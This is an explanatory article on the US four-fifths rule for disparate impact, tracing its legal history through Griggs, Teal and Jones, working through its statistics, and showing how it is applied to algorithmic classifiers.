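# The 80 percent rule for disparate impact and its use in testing and certifying algorithms

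## What the 80 percent rule says and where it came from

The 80 percent rule, or four-fifths rule, is a guideline that US federal agencies use to identify hiring procedures that may discriminate. When an employer selects people from one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence against the procedure. The rule dates from the 1970s. In 2015 five computer scientists, Feldman, Friedler, Moeller, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, turned it into a mathematical definition for testing data and algorithms.

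Suppose a warehouse chooses its loaders by asking each applicant to lift a heavy crate. A hundred men apply and the warehouse hires 50 of them. Sixty women apply and it hires 18. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome, so the rate is 50 percent for men and 30 percent for women. Dividing one group's rate by the rate of the comparison group gives the impact ratio:

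impact ratio = π0 / π1 = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

π0 is the selection rate of the minority group and π1 is that of the majority group. A ratio of 0.6 is below 0.8, so the lifting test looks suspect. If the warehouse had hired 24 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

Sex, like race, is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. In employment, that law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The warehouse's test is neutral on its face because it applies the same requirement to everyone, but it excludes women far more often than men. Lawyers call such an unequal effect disparate impact, and the federal guidelines that contain the 80 percent rule call it adverse impact. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as the warehouse would do if it turned women away without testing them.

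The lifting test is also what computer scientists call a classifier, a procedure that takes a person's recorded attributes and returns one of a fixed set of answers, such as hire or reject. A program that sorts résumés is a classifier too, which is why a rule for employers could be applied to algorithms.

### Griggs and the three-step claim

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, argued from 1966 that an employer's intent did not matter if a test kept out minority applicants and had no proven link to the job. The Supreme Court agreed in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

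Duke Power employed 95 people at its Dan River generating station in North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it kept Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. When it ended that policy, it required a high-school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also required new employees who wanted jobs outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it let existing workers without a diploma transfer if they passed a test of general intelligence and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions.

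The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, so the Court of Appeals let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. It held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The standard is business necessity, meaning that an employer may not use a requirement that excludes Black applicants unless it relates to performance on the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements did. A vice-president testified that the company had judged they would improve the workforce. The Court also said that the Act does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, so an employer may use a test that excludes one group more than another if it shows that the test measures what the job requires.

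In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court reduced the employer's burden to producing evidence of a business justification, and employees had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which, as *The Roots of Disparate Impact* recounts, wrote the disparate-impact claim into Title VII and required the employer to prove its defence.

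The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) summarises the resulting claim in three steps. In the warehouse case, a rejected woman must first show that the lifting test causes the disparate impact. The warehouse can then defend itself by showing that the test is job related and "consistent with business necessity", which may be easy if loaders lift such crates all day. The woman can still win by showing that the warehouse refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves its legitimate needs with less disparate impact. If the loaders actually move crates with hand trucks, a test with a hand truck would be an obvious candidate.

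These steps don't specify how large a gap has to be. *Griggs* describes requirements that disqualified Black applicants at a "substantially higher rate", and the 1991 Act sets no figure either. Agencies that had to decide which employers to investigate wanted a measure they could calculate.

### Where the number came from

The 80 percent rule comes from California's Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, a panel of 32 professionals that the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The commission published the rule in October 1972 in the State of California Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Thomas, in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, identifies those guidelines as the first government document to refer to the rule in connection with disparate impact.

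Employers in California already had to follow two very similar sets of federal testing guidelines, and the committee chose to explain the federal wording instead of adding a third set. The 80 percent figure was part of its explanation of "discrimination" in those guidelines. The state would find an adverse effect only if two conditions held. The difference between the groups' rejection rates had to be statistically significant at the .05 level, meaning that a gap that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the groups really had equal chances. The protected group's acceptance rate also had to be below 80 percent of the rate for the remaining applicants; at 80 percent or above, adverse effect was absent "by definition".

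The 80 percent threshold was originally a safe harbour for employers. In California, a ratio of 0.85 was enough to rule out adverse impact, but a ratio of 0.7 showed it only if the difference was also statistically significant.

There is little record of why the threshold is 80 percent rather than 75 or 90. The California definition came with no derivation, and Thomas gives no reason for the figure. When the federal agencies adopted it, they defended the use of a ratio at some length but not the choice of this one. It was most likely a judgement about how big a gap deserves official attention. Nothing in these documents ties it to a statistical or economic calculation, so finding 0.8 hard-coded in auditing software is no reason to think one lies behind it.

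Federal agencies adopted the 80 percent figure in stages. The Labor Department office that polices federal contractors endorsed the rule in a guidance memorandum of July 1974, but a text common to all the agencies took longer. The fullest account is *Statement on Behalf of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Inc.*, the law professor Patrick Patterson's testimony to a House subcommittee. By 1972 the EEOC, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission each had their own testing guidelines, and Congress created a coordinating council to reconcile the agencies' policies. In 1976 the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission agreed on a common set of guidelines. The EEOC disliked parts of it and reissued its own guidelines from 1970. According to Patterson, the agencies disagreed about details, including which statistical analysis should show adverse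 impact, but never about the principle in *Griggs*.

A joint draft followed in December 1977. More than 200 organisations and individuals sent written comments, and the agencies held a full day of hearings in April 1978. On August 25, 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice published the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which took effect a month later.

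### Section 4(D), clause by clause

The rule is one paragraph of the Uniform Guidelines, section 4(D) (EEOC, 1978). What most people know as the 80 percent rule is all in its first sentence. Enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate for "any race, sex, or ethnic group" as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally will not if it is greater than four-fifths.

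The comparison is with the group that has the highest rate, whichever that is. California had compared the protected group with everyone else. Under the federal wording, an employer with applicants from five ethnic groups finds the best-performing group and divides each of the other four rates by that one. If women do best in some pool, it is the men's rate that needs checking. (Whether a court would hear a disparate-impact claim from white men is a separate question, which Didech (2022), in *The Extension of Disparate Impact Theory to White Men*, takes up.)

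The sentence uses "generally" for rates on both sides of the line, dropping California's "by definition". It covers rates less than four-fifths and rates greater than four-fifths, but omits a rate of exactly four-fifths. Thomas works through such a case and infers no disparate impact. The definition by Feldman and colleagues, which Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) quote in full in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as disparate impact. Few real pools will fall exactly on the line, but the omission suggests that the drafters meant it loosely.

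Under the next sentence, gaps too small to fall below the 80 percent line may still amount to adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Thomas's own example shows why the agencies wanted this. An employer has 5,000 protected and 5,000 other candidates, and selects all of the others but only 4,000 of the protected group. The ratio is 0.8, exactly on the line. But all 1,000 rejected candidates come from the protected group, which chance could not plausibly explain, and 1,000 lost opportunities is a practical difference by most standards. An agency could reasonably read the text as allowing it to pursue that employer.

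Small gaps can also count as adverse impact if the employer's conduct has disproportionately discouraged applicants of one race, sex or ethnic group. If a firm is known for throwing away applications from Black candidates, few Black candidates will apply, and those who do may be unusually strong. Because the calculation leaves out people who never applied, the firm could then have a high ratio as a result of its own discrimination.

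There are also two exceptions in the employer's favour. Under the first, a ratio below 80 percent may not show adverse impact if the difference rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Suppose an employer has five male and five female applicants and hires three of the men and two of the women. The selection rates are 60 and 40 percent, so the ratio is 0.67, below the line. Hiring one more woman would have raised the ratio to 1, so it is very weak evidence about the selection procedure.

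The other exception covers recruitment that distorts the applicant pool. Suppose a firm normally hires 20 of 100 male applicants and 10 of 50 female applicants, a ratio of 1. It then runs a campaign to attract women, which brings in 50 more, many with little experience, and it hires two of them. The firm now hires 12 women instead of 10, but the women's selection rate falls to 12 percent and the ratio to 0.6. Without the exception, the rule would penalise the firm for trying to recruit women and give it a reason to call off the campaign.

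The last two sentences of section 4(D) concern missing evidence. If an employer's figures suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider the procedure's results over a longer period, or its results when another employer used it in the same way in similar circumstances. If the employer has kept no figures, the agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure, provided the employer also has fewer members of a group in the job than the relevant labour market would suggest.

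Under section 4(C), the agencies look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process. If that shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine the separate parts, such as a written test and an interview. According to the introduction to the Guidelines, employers need not determine adverse impact for groups that make up less than 2 percent of the relevant labour force.

### A rule of thumb for enforcement

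In their introduction, in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, the agencies call the 80 percent rule a "rule of thumb" and say it is not a legal definition of discrimination. They describe it as a practical device to keep enforcement agencies' attention on serious discrepancies in hiring and promotion.

Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, which the exceptions can rebut. Adverse impact, once established, counts as discrimination under section 3(A) unless the employer has validated the procedure or can justify it in another way the Guidelines allow. Validating a procedure means producing evidence, by professional methods, that it relates to job performance. An employer who fails the 80 percent test then has to remove the impact or justify the procedure, while one who passes can usually ignore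 the rest of the Guidelines. Failing can be expensive, since validation studies cost money, but it does not by itself break the law.

Before the rule was adopted, some employers and professionals argued that the basic test should be statistical significance. Some civil rights groups objected that a four-fifths line would permit some unlawful discrimination. It would, because an employer that selected one group at 85 percent of another's rate would usually face no further inquiry. The EEOC and its partner agencies disagreed with both groups. They answered that most employers do not hire or promote enough people into most jobs for statistical significance to work as the main test, and that courts had found adverse impact without it, as in *Griggs*.

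The point about small employers is a good one. With ten applicants, even a large difference in treatment will rarely reach statistical significance, so a significance test alone would leave small firms almost unmonitored. But the ratio is also least reliable in small pools, as the case of the five men and five women shows. The agencies dealt with this through exceptions, which allow statistical significance to excuse a ratio below 80 percent or help establish disparate impact when the ratio is above it. The version of the rule that later became famous leaves out the significance test.

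In 1979 the agencies issued questions and answers that loosened the rule further. As Patterson quotes them, determining adverse impact "is not purely arithmetic", and the four-fifths figure provides a numerical basis for "drawing an initial inference and for requiring additional information".

These assurances did not satisfy everyone. In 1983 the EEOC asked for comments on the record-keeping provisions, and in July 1984 it voted to review the Guidelines as a whole. In a 1985 White House budget office publication, its chairman, Clarence Thomas, who later joined the Supreme Court, called the Guidelines a "fundamentally flawed approach" and complained that they defined discrimination by "a mechanical statistical rule". In his view, they assumed that all groups would succeed at equal rates if there were no unlawful discrimination. He announced major revisions for a vote in February 1986.

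Patterson replied that the Guidelines impose no mechanical rule and pointed to the exceptions in section 4(D). Patterson has the better argument about the wording. The chairman's complaint better describes what employers experience, because a firm whose ratio drops below 0.8 has to start justifying itself even if no one has accused it of discrimination. The revision did not happen, and the 2024 edition of the federal code still carried section 4(D), last amended in 1981. The present federal effort to withdraw the Guidelines would remove that text.

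## Calculating the ratio and checking it against chance

Choosing the inputs for the 80 percent rule takes longer than calculating the ratio. An employer can often move the ratio across the 80 percent threshold by changing which people or which outcome it counts.

The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) includes an example of an employer that hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and only the last indicates adverse impact. The agencies therefore do not treat the Hispanic ratio as adverse impact, although it is exactly four-fifths, a case that section 4(D) does not cover.

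### Whom to count

Under the 1979 answers, an applicant is anyone who has shown an interest in being considered, either on a form or aloud, depending on how the employer recruits. Someone who withdraws voluntarily at any stage no longer counts as an applicant. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for night work and the firm hires 40 of the men and 30 of the women, a ratio of 0.75. If 20 of the women it did not hire had withdrawn after learning the hours, the women's rate would be 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent, and the ratio would be 0.94, even though the firm hired the same people. The agencies therefore told employers to keep records of everyone who was an applicant at any stage, and warned that an employer may have to justify a standard that disproportionately discourages one group.

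A very small group can also distort the comparison if it has the highest pass rate, because every other group is then measured against it. A minimum group size helps prevent this. For hiring, the agencies' minimum is 2 percent of either the applicants or the labour force. In 1978 Connecticut gave a promotion exam to 329 candidates, whose results the Supreme Court set out in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). White candidates had the highest pass rate, 79.5 percent. Two of the three American Indian candidates passed. If the third had also passed, that group's rate would have been 100 percent and the ratio for the 259 white candidates would have been 0.795, so one person's result would have created apparent adverse impact against them.

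The agencies compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but they do not require comparisons between combinations such as Black women and white men. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup, but it can. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four subgroups and a firm hires 50 white women, 50 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. It has hired 40 percent of each sex and each race, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1, but it has hired Black women at only 60 percent of the rate for white women. An employer with enough applicants has good reason to run these comparisons anyway.

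An employer also has to calculate the ratio separately for each job. Say a company hires 80 percent of the people who apply to its warehouse and 10 percent of those who apply to its office, regardless of sex. If 90 men and 10 women apply to the warehouse, and 10 men and 90 women to the office, the company hires 73 of the 100 men and 17 of the 100 women. The combined ratio is 0.23, although the ratio for each job is 1. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Combining jobs can also hide a real gap. If an employer gives one test to applicants for many jobs, however, the agencies allow the employer to assess the test itself on the combined results.

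### Three groups and two stages

Now suppose that a bus company hires drivers in two stages, a written test and then an interview. One year's records look like this:

| Group | Applied | Passed test | Hired | Pass rate on test | Hiring rate after interview | Overall hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 160 | 80 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Black | 100 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
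| Hispanic | 50 | 36 | 15 | 72% | 42% | 30% |

For the whole process, white applicants have the highest rate. The ratio is 36/40 = 0.90 for Black applicants and 30/40 = 0.75 for Hispanic applicants. The Hispanic ratio is below 0.80, so the company should look at the separate stages. White applicants also have the highest rate on the written test, where the ratio is 60/80 = 0.75 for Black applicants and 72/80 = 0.90 for Hispanic applicants. At the interview, Black applicants have the highest rate, 60 percent, and the ratio is 0.83 for white applicants and 0.69 for Hispanic applicants.

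The written test therefore disadvantages Black applicants, but the interview largely offsets this. Without Hispanic applicants, the company's bottom line would have passed, and the agencies would usually not have challenged the test. When the EEOC and its partners published the Guidelines in 1978, they described this policy as a choice about where to focus enforcement. They expressly left open whether the law allowed an applicant to challenge a single stage. Employers had argued that a balanced overall result meant there was no violation. Employees' representatives had answered that the right to equal treatment belongs to individuals, so hiring some members of a minority cannot excuse discrimination against others.

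The Supreme Court settled that question in *Teal*. Of 48 Black candidates for permanent posts as welfare supervisors, 26 passed Connecticut's exam, or 54 percent. Of 259 white candidates, 206 passed, or 80 percent, so the ratio of the pass rates was 0.68. Four Black employees who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the exam and sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9 percent) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5 percent). The bottom-line selection rate for Black candidates was therefore 1.7 times the rate for white candidates.

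The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was no defence. Title VII speaks of depriving "any individual" of employment opportunities, and the exam had done that to the four employees regardless of how other Black candidates fared. The state could still try to show that the exam measured skills a supervisor needs. Under this ruling, each pass-or-fail stage needs its own ratio in addition to the ratio for the final result. A Black applicant eliminated by the bus company's test could cite the test's ratio of 0.75, and the company could not defend the test by citing the final ratio of 0.90.

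### Passes and failures

The ratio also depends on whether it compares pass rates or failure rates. When almost everyone passes, the ratio of pass rates is very unlikely to fall below 80 percent, even if one group fails much more often than the other. If 98 percent of men and 92 percent of women pass a medical examination, the ratio of pass rates is 92/98 = 0.94, but women fail four times as often as men (8 percent against 2 percent). If the men's pass rate stayed at 98 percent, the women's would have to fall below 78.4 percent to violate the 80 percent rule, and women would then be failing nearly 11 times as often as men.

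The Guidelines use selection rates, so the standard calculation counts the people who pass. But in one of their own examples, the agencies judge the size of the effect by the people who fail. They suppose that refusing to hire anyone with an arrest record would exclude 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of other white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, and the ratio is 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures rest on a large sample and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded.

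In *What Happened in Hazelwood*, the statisticians Meier, Sacks and Zabell (1984) give the figures for two court decisions that are hard to reconcile. In *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* (1979), 248 of 277 Black clerks and 453 of 469 white clerks passed a test for promotion, so the ratio of their pass rates was 0.93. Black clerks failed three times as often, but the district court did not think the difference substantial, and the appeals court upheld its decision. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), a railroad turned away 174 of 3,282 Black applicants and 118 of 5,206 white applicants because they had criminal convictions. The ratio of selection rates was 0.97, closer to equality than in *Moore*, but the court compared the rejection rates and ruled for the applicant who had sued.

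The difference between the rates in the medical examination is 6 percentage points whether one counts passes or failures. The odds ratio also describes the same gap either way. A woman's odds of passing are 92 to 8, or 11.5, and a man's are 98 to 2, or 49, so the ratio is 0.23. Counting failures gives the reciprocal, 4.3. Neither measure is as easy to explain to a personnel department as "women pass at 94 percent of the men's rate", which may be why the simple ratio has lasted.

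### Could chance explain the gap?

In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim describe two firms that each hire 30 percent of their male applicants and 20 percent of their female applicants. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but one had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. Chance could produce the smaller firm's gap far more easily, but the ratio does not reflect this difference.

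A significance test supplies the missing figure, the p-value, which is how often equal chances would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The conventional threshold is the 5 percent that California used. For large pools the usual method is the two-proportion z test:

z = (π1 − π0) / √[ π(1 − π)(1/n1 + 1/n0) ]

Here π1 and π0 are the two selection rates, n1 and n0 are the numbers of applicants in each group, and π is the selection rate for both groups together. The denominator is the standard error, which measures how large a gap chance typically produces in pools of that size. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 5 percent, counting gaps in either direction.

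An employer that selects 50 percent of 5,000 men and 47 percent of 5,000 women has a ratio of 0.94, so it easily passes the 80 percent rule. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The combined rate is 0.485, the standard error is about 0.01, and the gap is 0.03, so z is 3 and p is about 0.003. For Raghavan and Kim's larger firm, z is only 1.63 and p is about 0.10. Its disparity is better evidence than the small firm's, as they say, but it is not significant either by the usual convention. At those selection rates, it would take about 145 applicants of each sex to reach significance.

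The z test relies on an approximation that is unreliable in small pools. Fisher's exact test avoids it by counting the possible outcomes. Suppose a firm selects 9 of 10 men and 6 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.67. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 people out of 20. Exactly nine men are chosen in 2,100 of them, and all ten in 252. That makes 2,352 ways to favour men at least this much, and there are as many ways to favour women, for a total of 4,704. Dividing 4,704 by 15,504 gives a p-value of 0.30, which means that a firm choosing 15 people at random would see a gap at least this large about 30 percent of the time.

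This result doesn't show that the firm treated women fairly, because with only ten men and ten women the test can detect only extreme differences. If the firm had taken all ten men and six of the women, p would still be 0.09. The p-value also isn't the probability that chance explains the difference. Meier and colleagues illustrate this confusion with a smudged fingerprint whose features occur in one person in 10,000. About 100 people in a city of a million would match it, so a suspect who matches is 99 percent likely to be innocent if there is no other evidence. A small p-value in a hiring case likewise has to be weighed with whatever else is known about the employer.

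A confidence interval is more informative than either the ratio or the p-value alone, because it gives the range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. Ratios are lopsided, so the common method works with logarithms. If the employer selected a people from the first group and b from the second, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√( 1/a − 1/n0 + 1/b − 1/n1 )

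where n0 and n1 are again the numbers of applicants. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 percent interval. For the ten men and ten women it runs from about 0.39 to 1.15 (a rough figure, since this method is also an approximation). The data are compatible with severe disadvantage and with a slight advantage for women. For the 5,000 men and 5,000 women it runs from 0.90 to 0.98. That excludes a ratio of 1, so the gap is probably real, and it excludes 0.8, so the gap is probably small.

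A cruder check offered by the agencies, which needs no formula, is to see whether the result reverses when one selection moves from the favoured group to the other. In their example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20 percent) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15 percent), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the rates would be 20 percent for Black applicants and under 19 percent for white applicants. The agencies would generally take no action on numbers like these unless the lower rate became a pattern over time.

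This check catches only the weakest results. In the pool of ten men and ten women, moving one selection from the men to the women leaves eight men and seven women selected. Men are still ahead, even though Fisher's test shows that chance could easily account for the original result. An employer whose result passes the check still needs a significance test before concluding anything.

The agencies rarely ask for a significance test. Meier and colleagues, who otherwise defend the 80 percent rule, call the 1979 answers "confusing to the point of incoherence". They also report that significance lost the role it had in California's rule partly because compliance officers had trouble performing the tests in the field.

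### How often the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule can indicate adverse impact when every group has the same chance of passing, or miss it when the chances differ. Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, calculated the probability of each error for two and three groups over a range of true passing rates, and found that both were large in many situations. A companion paper, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979), derived exact error probabilities for an employer with a fixed number of places to fill.

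Rough calculations show why the errors are so large. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each have a true selection rate of 20 percent. One group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance about two times in five. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this happens a little over 1 percent of the time. It is also rare with 100 in each group if the true rate is 80 percent, because a few more or fewer selections make little proportional difference to a high rate. False alarms are therefore most likely for small employers and those that reject most applicants. The rule also commonly misses real disparities. If a procedure truly selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, a ratio of 0.7, a pool of 50 men and 50 women will still pass the 80 percent rule nearly 30 percent of the time.

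False alarms are even more likely when there are more groups, because the rule compares the lowest selection rate with the highest, and chance pushes these further apart as the number of groups grows. Greenberg calculated how many applicants each group would need, with up to ten groups, before equally able groups could be expected to satisfy the rule.

Real selection usually has several stages. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated two-stage procedures. They generated random pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 applicants and varied the minority share and the fraction selected. In their first study, the minority and majority applicants came from identical populations, so any sign of adverse impact was false. With 200 applicants, 12 percent of them from the minority, and selection rates of 10 or 30 percent, the rule gave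 a false alarm between 10 and 35 percent of the time. At a selection rate of 10 percent, the employer would expect to choose only two or three of the 24 minority applicants, so choosing one more or one fewer changes the ratio substantially.

When the researchers added a significance test after every breach of the rule, false alarms became much rarer. They used Fisher's exact test for the two smaller pools and a chi-squared test for the largest. For two groups, the chi-squared test is equivalent to the z test. They recommend using the rule and a significance test together, which is close to what California required in 1972.

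Their second study simulated groups whose average scores differed by the amounts psychologists have found in practice. An employer that used a test of cognitive ability followed by a structured interview breached the rule in about 75 percent of runs. Most of these breaches were not statistical false alarms, because the groups' scores did differ. Whether they reflect unlawful discrimination depends on whether the test predicts job performance, which selection rates do not measure.

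Later work has tried to predict the ratio or replace it. De Corte and Lievens, in *The Risk of Adverse Impact in Selections Based on a Test*, derived the ratio's exact distribution for an employer that hires in order of test score and knows how far the groups' average scores differ. Before using the test, such an employer can estimate its risk of falling below 0.8. Ercan (2012), in *Assessing Adverse Impact*, compared the rule with two significance tests and proposed a new measure of practical significance because very large samples are difficult to judge.

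Meier and colleagues' defence of the 80 percent rule is also based on large samples. No two groups have precisely equal pass rates, so an employer with enough applicants will almost certainly fail a significance test, however trivial the gap. In their example, a smaller employer with 320 Black and 320 white applicants and underlying pass rates of 65 and 70 percent has about a 23 percent chance of failing the significance test. It would almost never fail the 80 percent rule, because its true ratio is 0.93.

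They also doubt the assumption that each decision is an independent draw. Suppose an employer selects 40 of 100 people from one group and 60 of 100 from another. The gap is 2.83 standard errors if all 200 outcomes are independent. But if applicants come in clusters of four who succeed or fail together, each group has only 25 independent outcomes, and the same gap is 1.41 standard errors. People who trained at the same school or heard of the job from the same friend may behave a little like this. A threshold for the size of the gap gives some protection against such mistakes, because a result that is barely significant under ideal assumptions may not be significant under realistic ones.

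### Standard deviations in court

Courts usually measure significance in standard deviations, which in this setting are the same units as z. The practice comes from jury selection cases. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court remarked that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations between the expected and observed numbers would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random. A few months later, the Court applied the method to employment in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977).

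The government had accused a suburban school district near St. Louis of deliberately refusing to hire Black teachers. Over two school years the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black, or 3.7 percent. There were no reliable figures for applicants, so the Court compared hiring with the local supply of teachers. If the relevant market included the city of St. Louis, 15.4 percent of teachers were Black, and the expected number of Black hires was about 62. The actual number was more than six standard deviations lower. If the market was the surrounding county alone, 5.7 percent of teachers were Black, and the expected number was about 23. The actual number was then less than two standard deviations lower. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which market was relevant.

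The Court added that it was not requiring precise calculations of significance in every case. Its point was that the choice of comparison can decide the result, as can the choice of applicants in an impact ratio. The weaker comparison was closer to significance than "less than two" suggests. Justice Stevens, dissenting, noted that one of his law clerks had put the likelihood of so large a disparity at only about 5 percent. The clerk had evidently counted only shortfalls of Black teachers. Counting surpluses of the same size as well raises the figure to roughly 8 percent.

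The most direct judicial comparison of the ratio with the significance test is *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), from the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (1.3 percent), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white officers and cadets (just under 0.3 percent). Officers who had lost their jobs said the test gave false positives for hair types common among Black people, which the department disputed.

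The ratio of pass rates was 0.99, but Black officers failed almost five times as often, and the gap was more than seven standard deviations. The trial judge ruled for the department. According to the employment lawyers Califano and Kappelman (2012), he held that the 80 percent rule concerns selection, so looking at failures was contrary to its purpose. The First Circuit reversed him on the threshold question of disparate impact. It held that a plaintiff with sound evidence of statistical significance need not also show a large disparity, and that the 80 percent rule cannot defeat such evidence.

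The First Circuit seriously considered the arguments for requiring practical significance as well. If a coin is tossed a million times, a result of 50.1 percent tails is statistically significant but has no practical importance. The EEOC's guidelines appear to require both kinds of significance. A tiny disparity is also unlikely to conceal an intent to discriminate, and an employer trying to remove such a disparity can't be sure that its new practice will do better. The Second Circuit had earlier rejected a claim because the disparity, though statistically significant, was small.

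The judges, however, could find no agreed way to measure practical significance, and thought the 80 percent rule a bad one. They imagined a police force with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that dismisses 90 of the Black officers and none of the white ones. The force passes because 82 percent of the Black officers keep their jobs. If the rule compared dismissal rates instead, the force would fail for dismissing a single Black officer and no white ones. Under the ordinary test, the force would fail if it gave raises to 12 white officers and 3 Black ones, though this would affect far fewer people than the 90 dismissals, and much less seriously.

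These examples show conclusively that the ratio of pass rates should not be used on its own, but they are a weaker argument against considering the size of the disparity at all. A test based on the difference between the rates, or on the number of people affected, would have flagged the 90 dismissals but not the single one. The 5 percent line is as much a convention as the 80 percent line. The First Circuit accepted it because the department had not challenged it, and did not rule on whether it applies generally. Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argued for the practical-significance requirement that the court had rejected.

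The First Circuit also left a statistical question unanswered in *Jones*. The department objected that many of the same officers took the test year after year, so adding up eight years counted them repeatedly as if they were new people. The objection is fair in principle, and Meier and colleagues raise the same one about clusters. But the department raised it late and without any estimate of its effect, and the court declined to consider it. The disparity was significant in at least three of the eight years taken separately.

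### Reporting the ratio with its uncertainty

An employer can avoid most of these disputes by fixing its choices before it looks at the results. It should write down which job and period it will examine, who counts as an applicant, which groups are large enough, and which stages it will test. It can then report the counts for each group and stage, so that anyone who prefers a different measure can calculate it. Next to the ratio of selection rates belong the difference in percentage points, the ratio of rejection rates, a 95 percent interval and a p-value from a named test. The bus company's three ratios below 0.8 come out as follows, with p-values from the z test:

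| Comparison | Selection rates | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio of rejection rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written test, Black and white | 60% and 80% | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.89) | 20 (9 to 31) | 2.0 | 0.0002 |
| Interview, Hispanic and Black | 42% and 60% | 0.69 (0.45 to 1.08) | 18 (−2 to 39) | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Whole process, Hispanic and white | 30% and 40% | 0.75 (0.48 to 1.18) | 10 (−4 to 24) | 1.2 | 0.19 |

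The written test and the whole process both have a ratio of 0.75, but the evidence of a real disparity is much stronger for the test. Chance almost certainly did not produce the gap on the test. If Black applicants had passed it at the white rate, 20 more of them would have gone on to an interview. The company should find out whether the test predicts good driving, even though its bottom-line ratio for Black applicants is 0.90.

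The shortfall in Hispanic hires is five people, and chance could have produced it. Moving one hire from a white to a Hispanic applicant would raise the ratio for Hispanic applicants to 0.81, although they would still be hired at a considerably lower rate. The company should also disclose that it made six comparisons, two at each stage and two for the whole process. At a 5 percent threshold, six independent comparisons would give at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. These six overlap, so the exact figure differs, but a single p-value of 0.04 among them would deserve some suspicion.

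For the Hispanic applicants, the sensible next step is to collect more data. If hiring continued at the same pace and selection rates, the gap would become statistically significant at the 5 percent level after about two and a quarter years.

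## Applying the ratio to an algorithm's decisions

An impact ratio needs only two facts about each person, their group and their outcome, so it works for a program's decisions as well as for a manager's. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, defined disparate impact for tables of data. (The conference version appeared in 2015.) In their notation X is the protected attribute, with 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority. Y is everything else on record about a person, and C is a yes-or-no outcome such as "will hire". Under their Definition 1.1, a data set has disparate impact if

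Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

This is the impact ratio π0/π1, written as probabilities.

As it stands, the definition describes the decisions already in the records. To test a classifier, one puts its answers in place of C for the same people and calculates again. The classifier's ratio can be much worse than that of the records. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, trained models to predict which borrowers would default. Borrowers in the lowest income quarter had defaulted 1.44 times as often as those in the highest, but one model predicted default for them 2.8 times as often. (Default is the bad outcome, so here a ratio above 1 is the harmful direction.)

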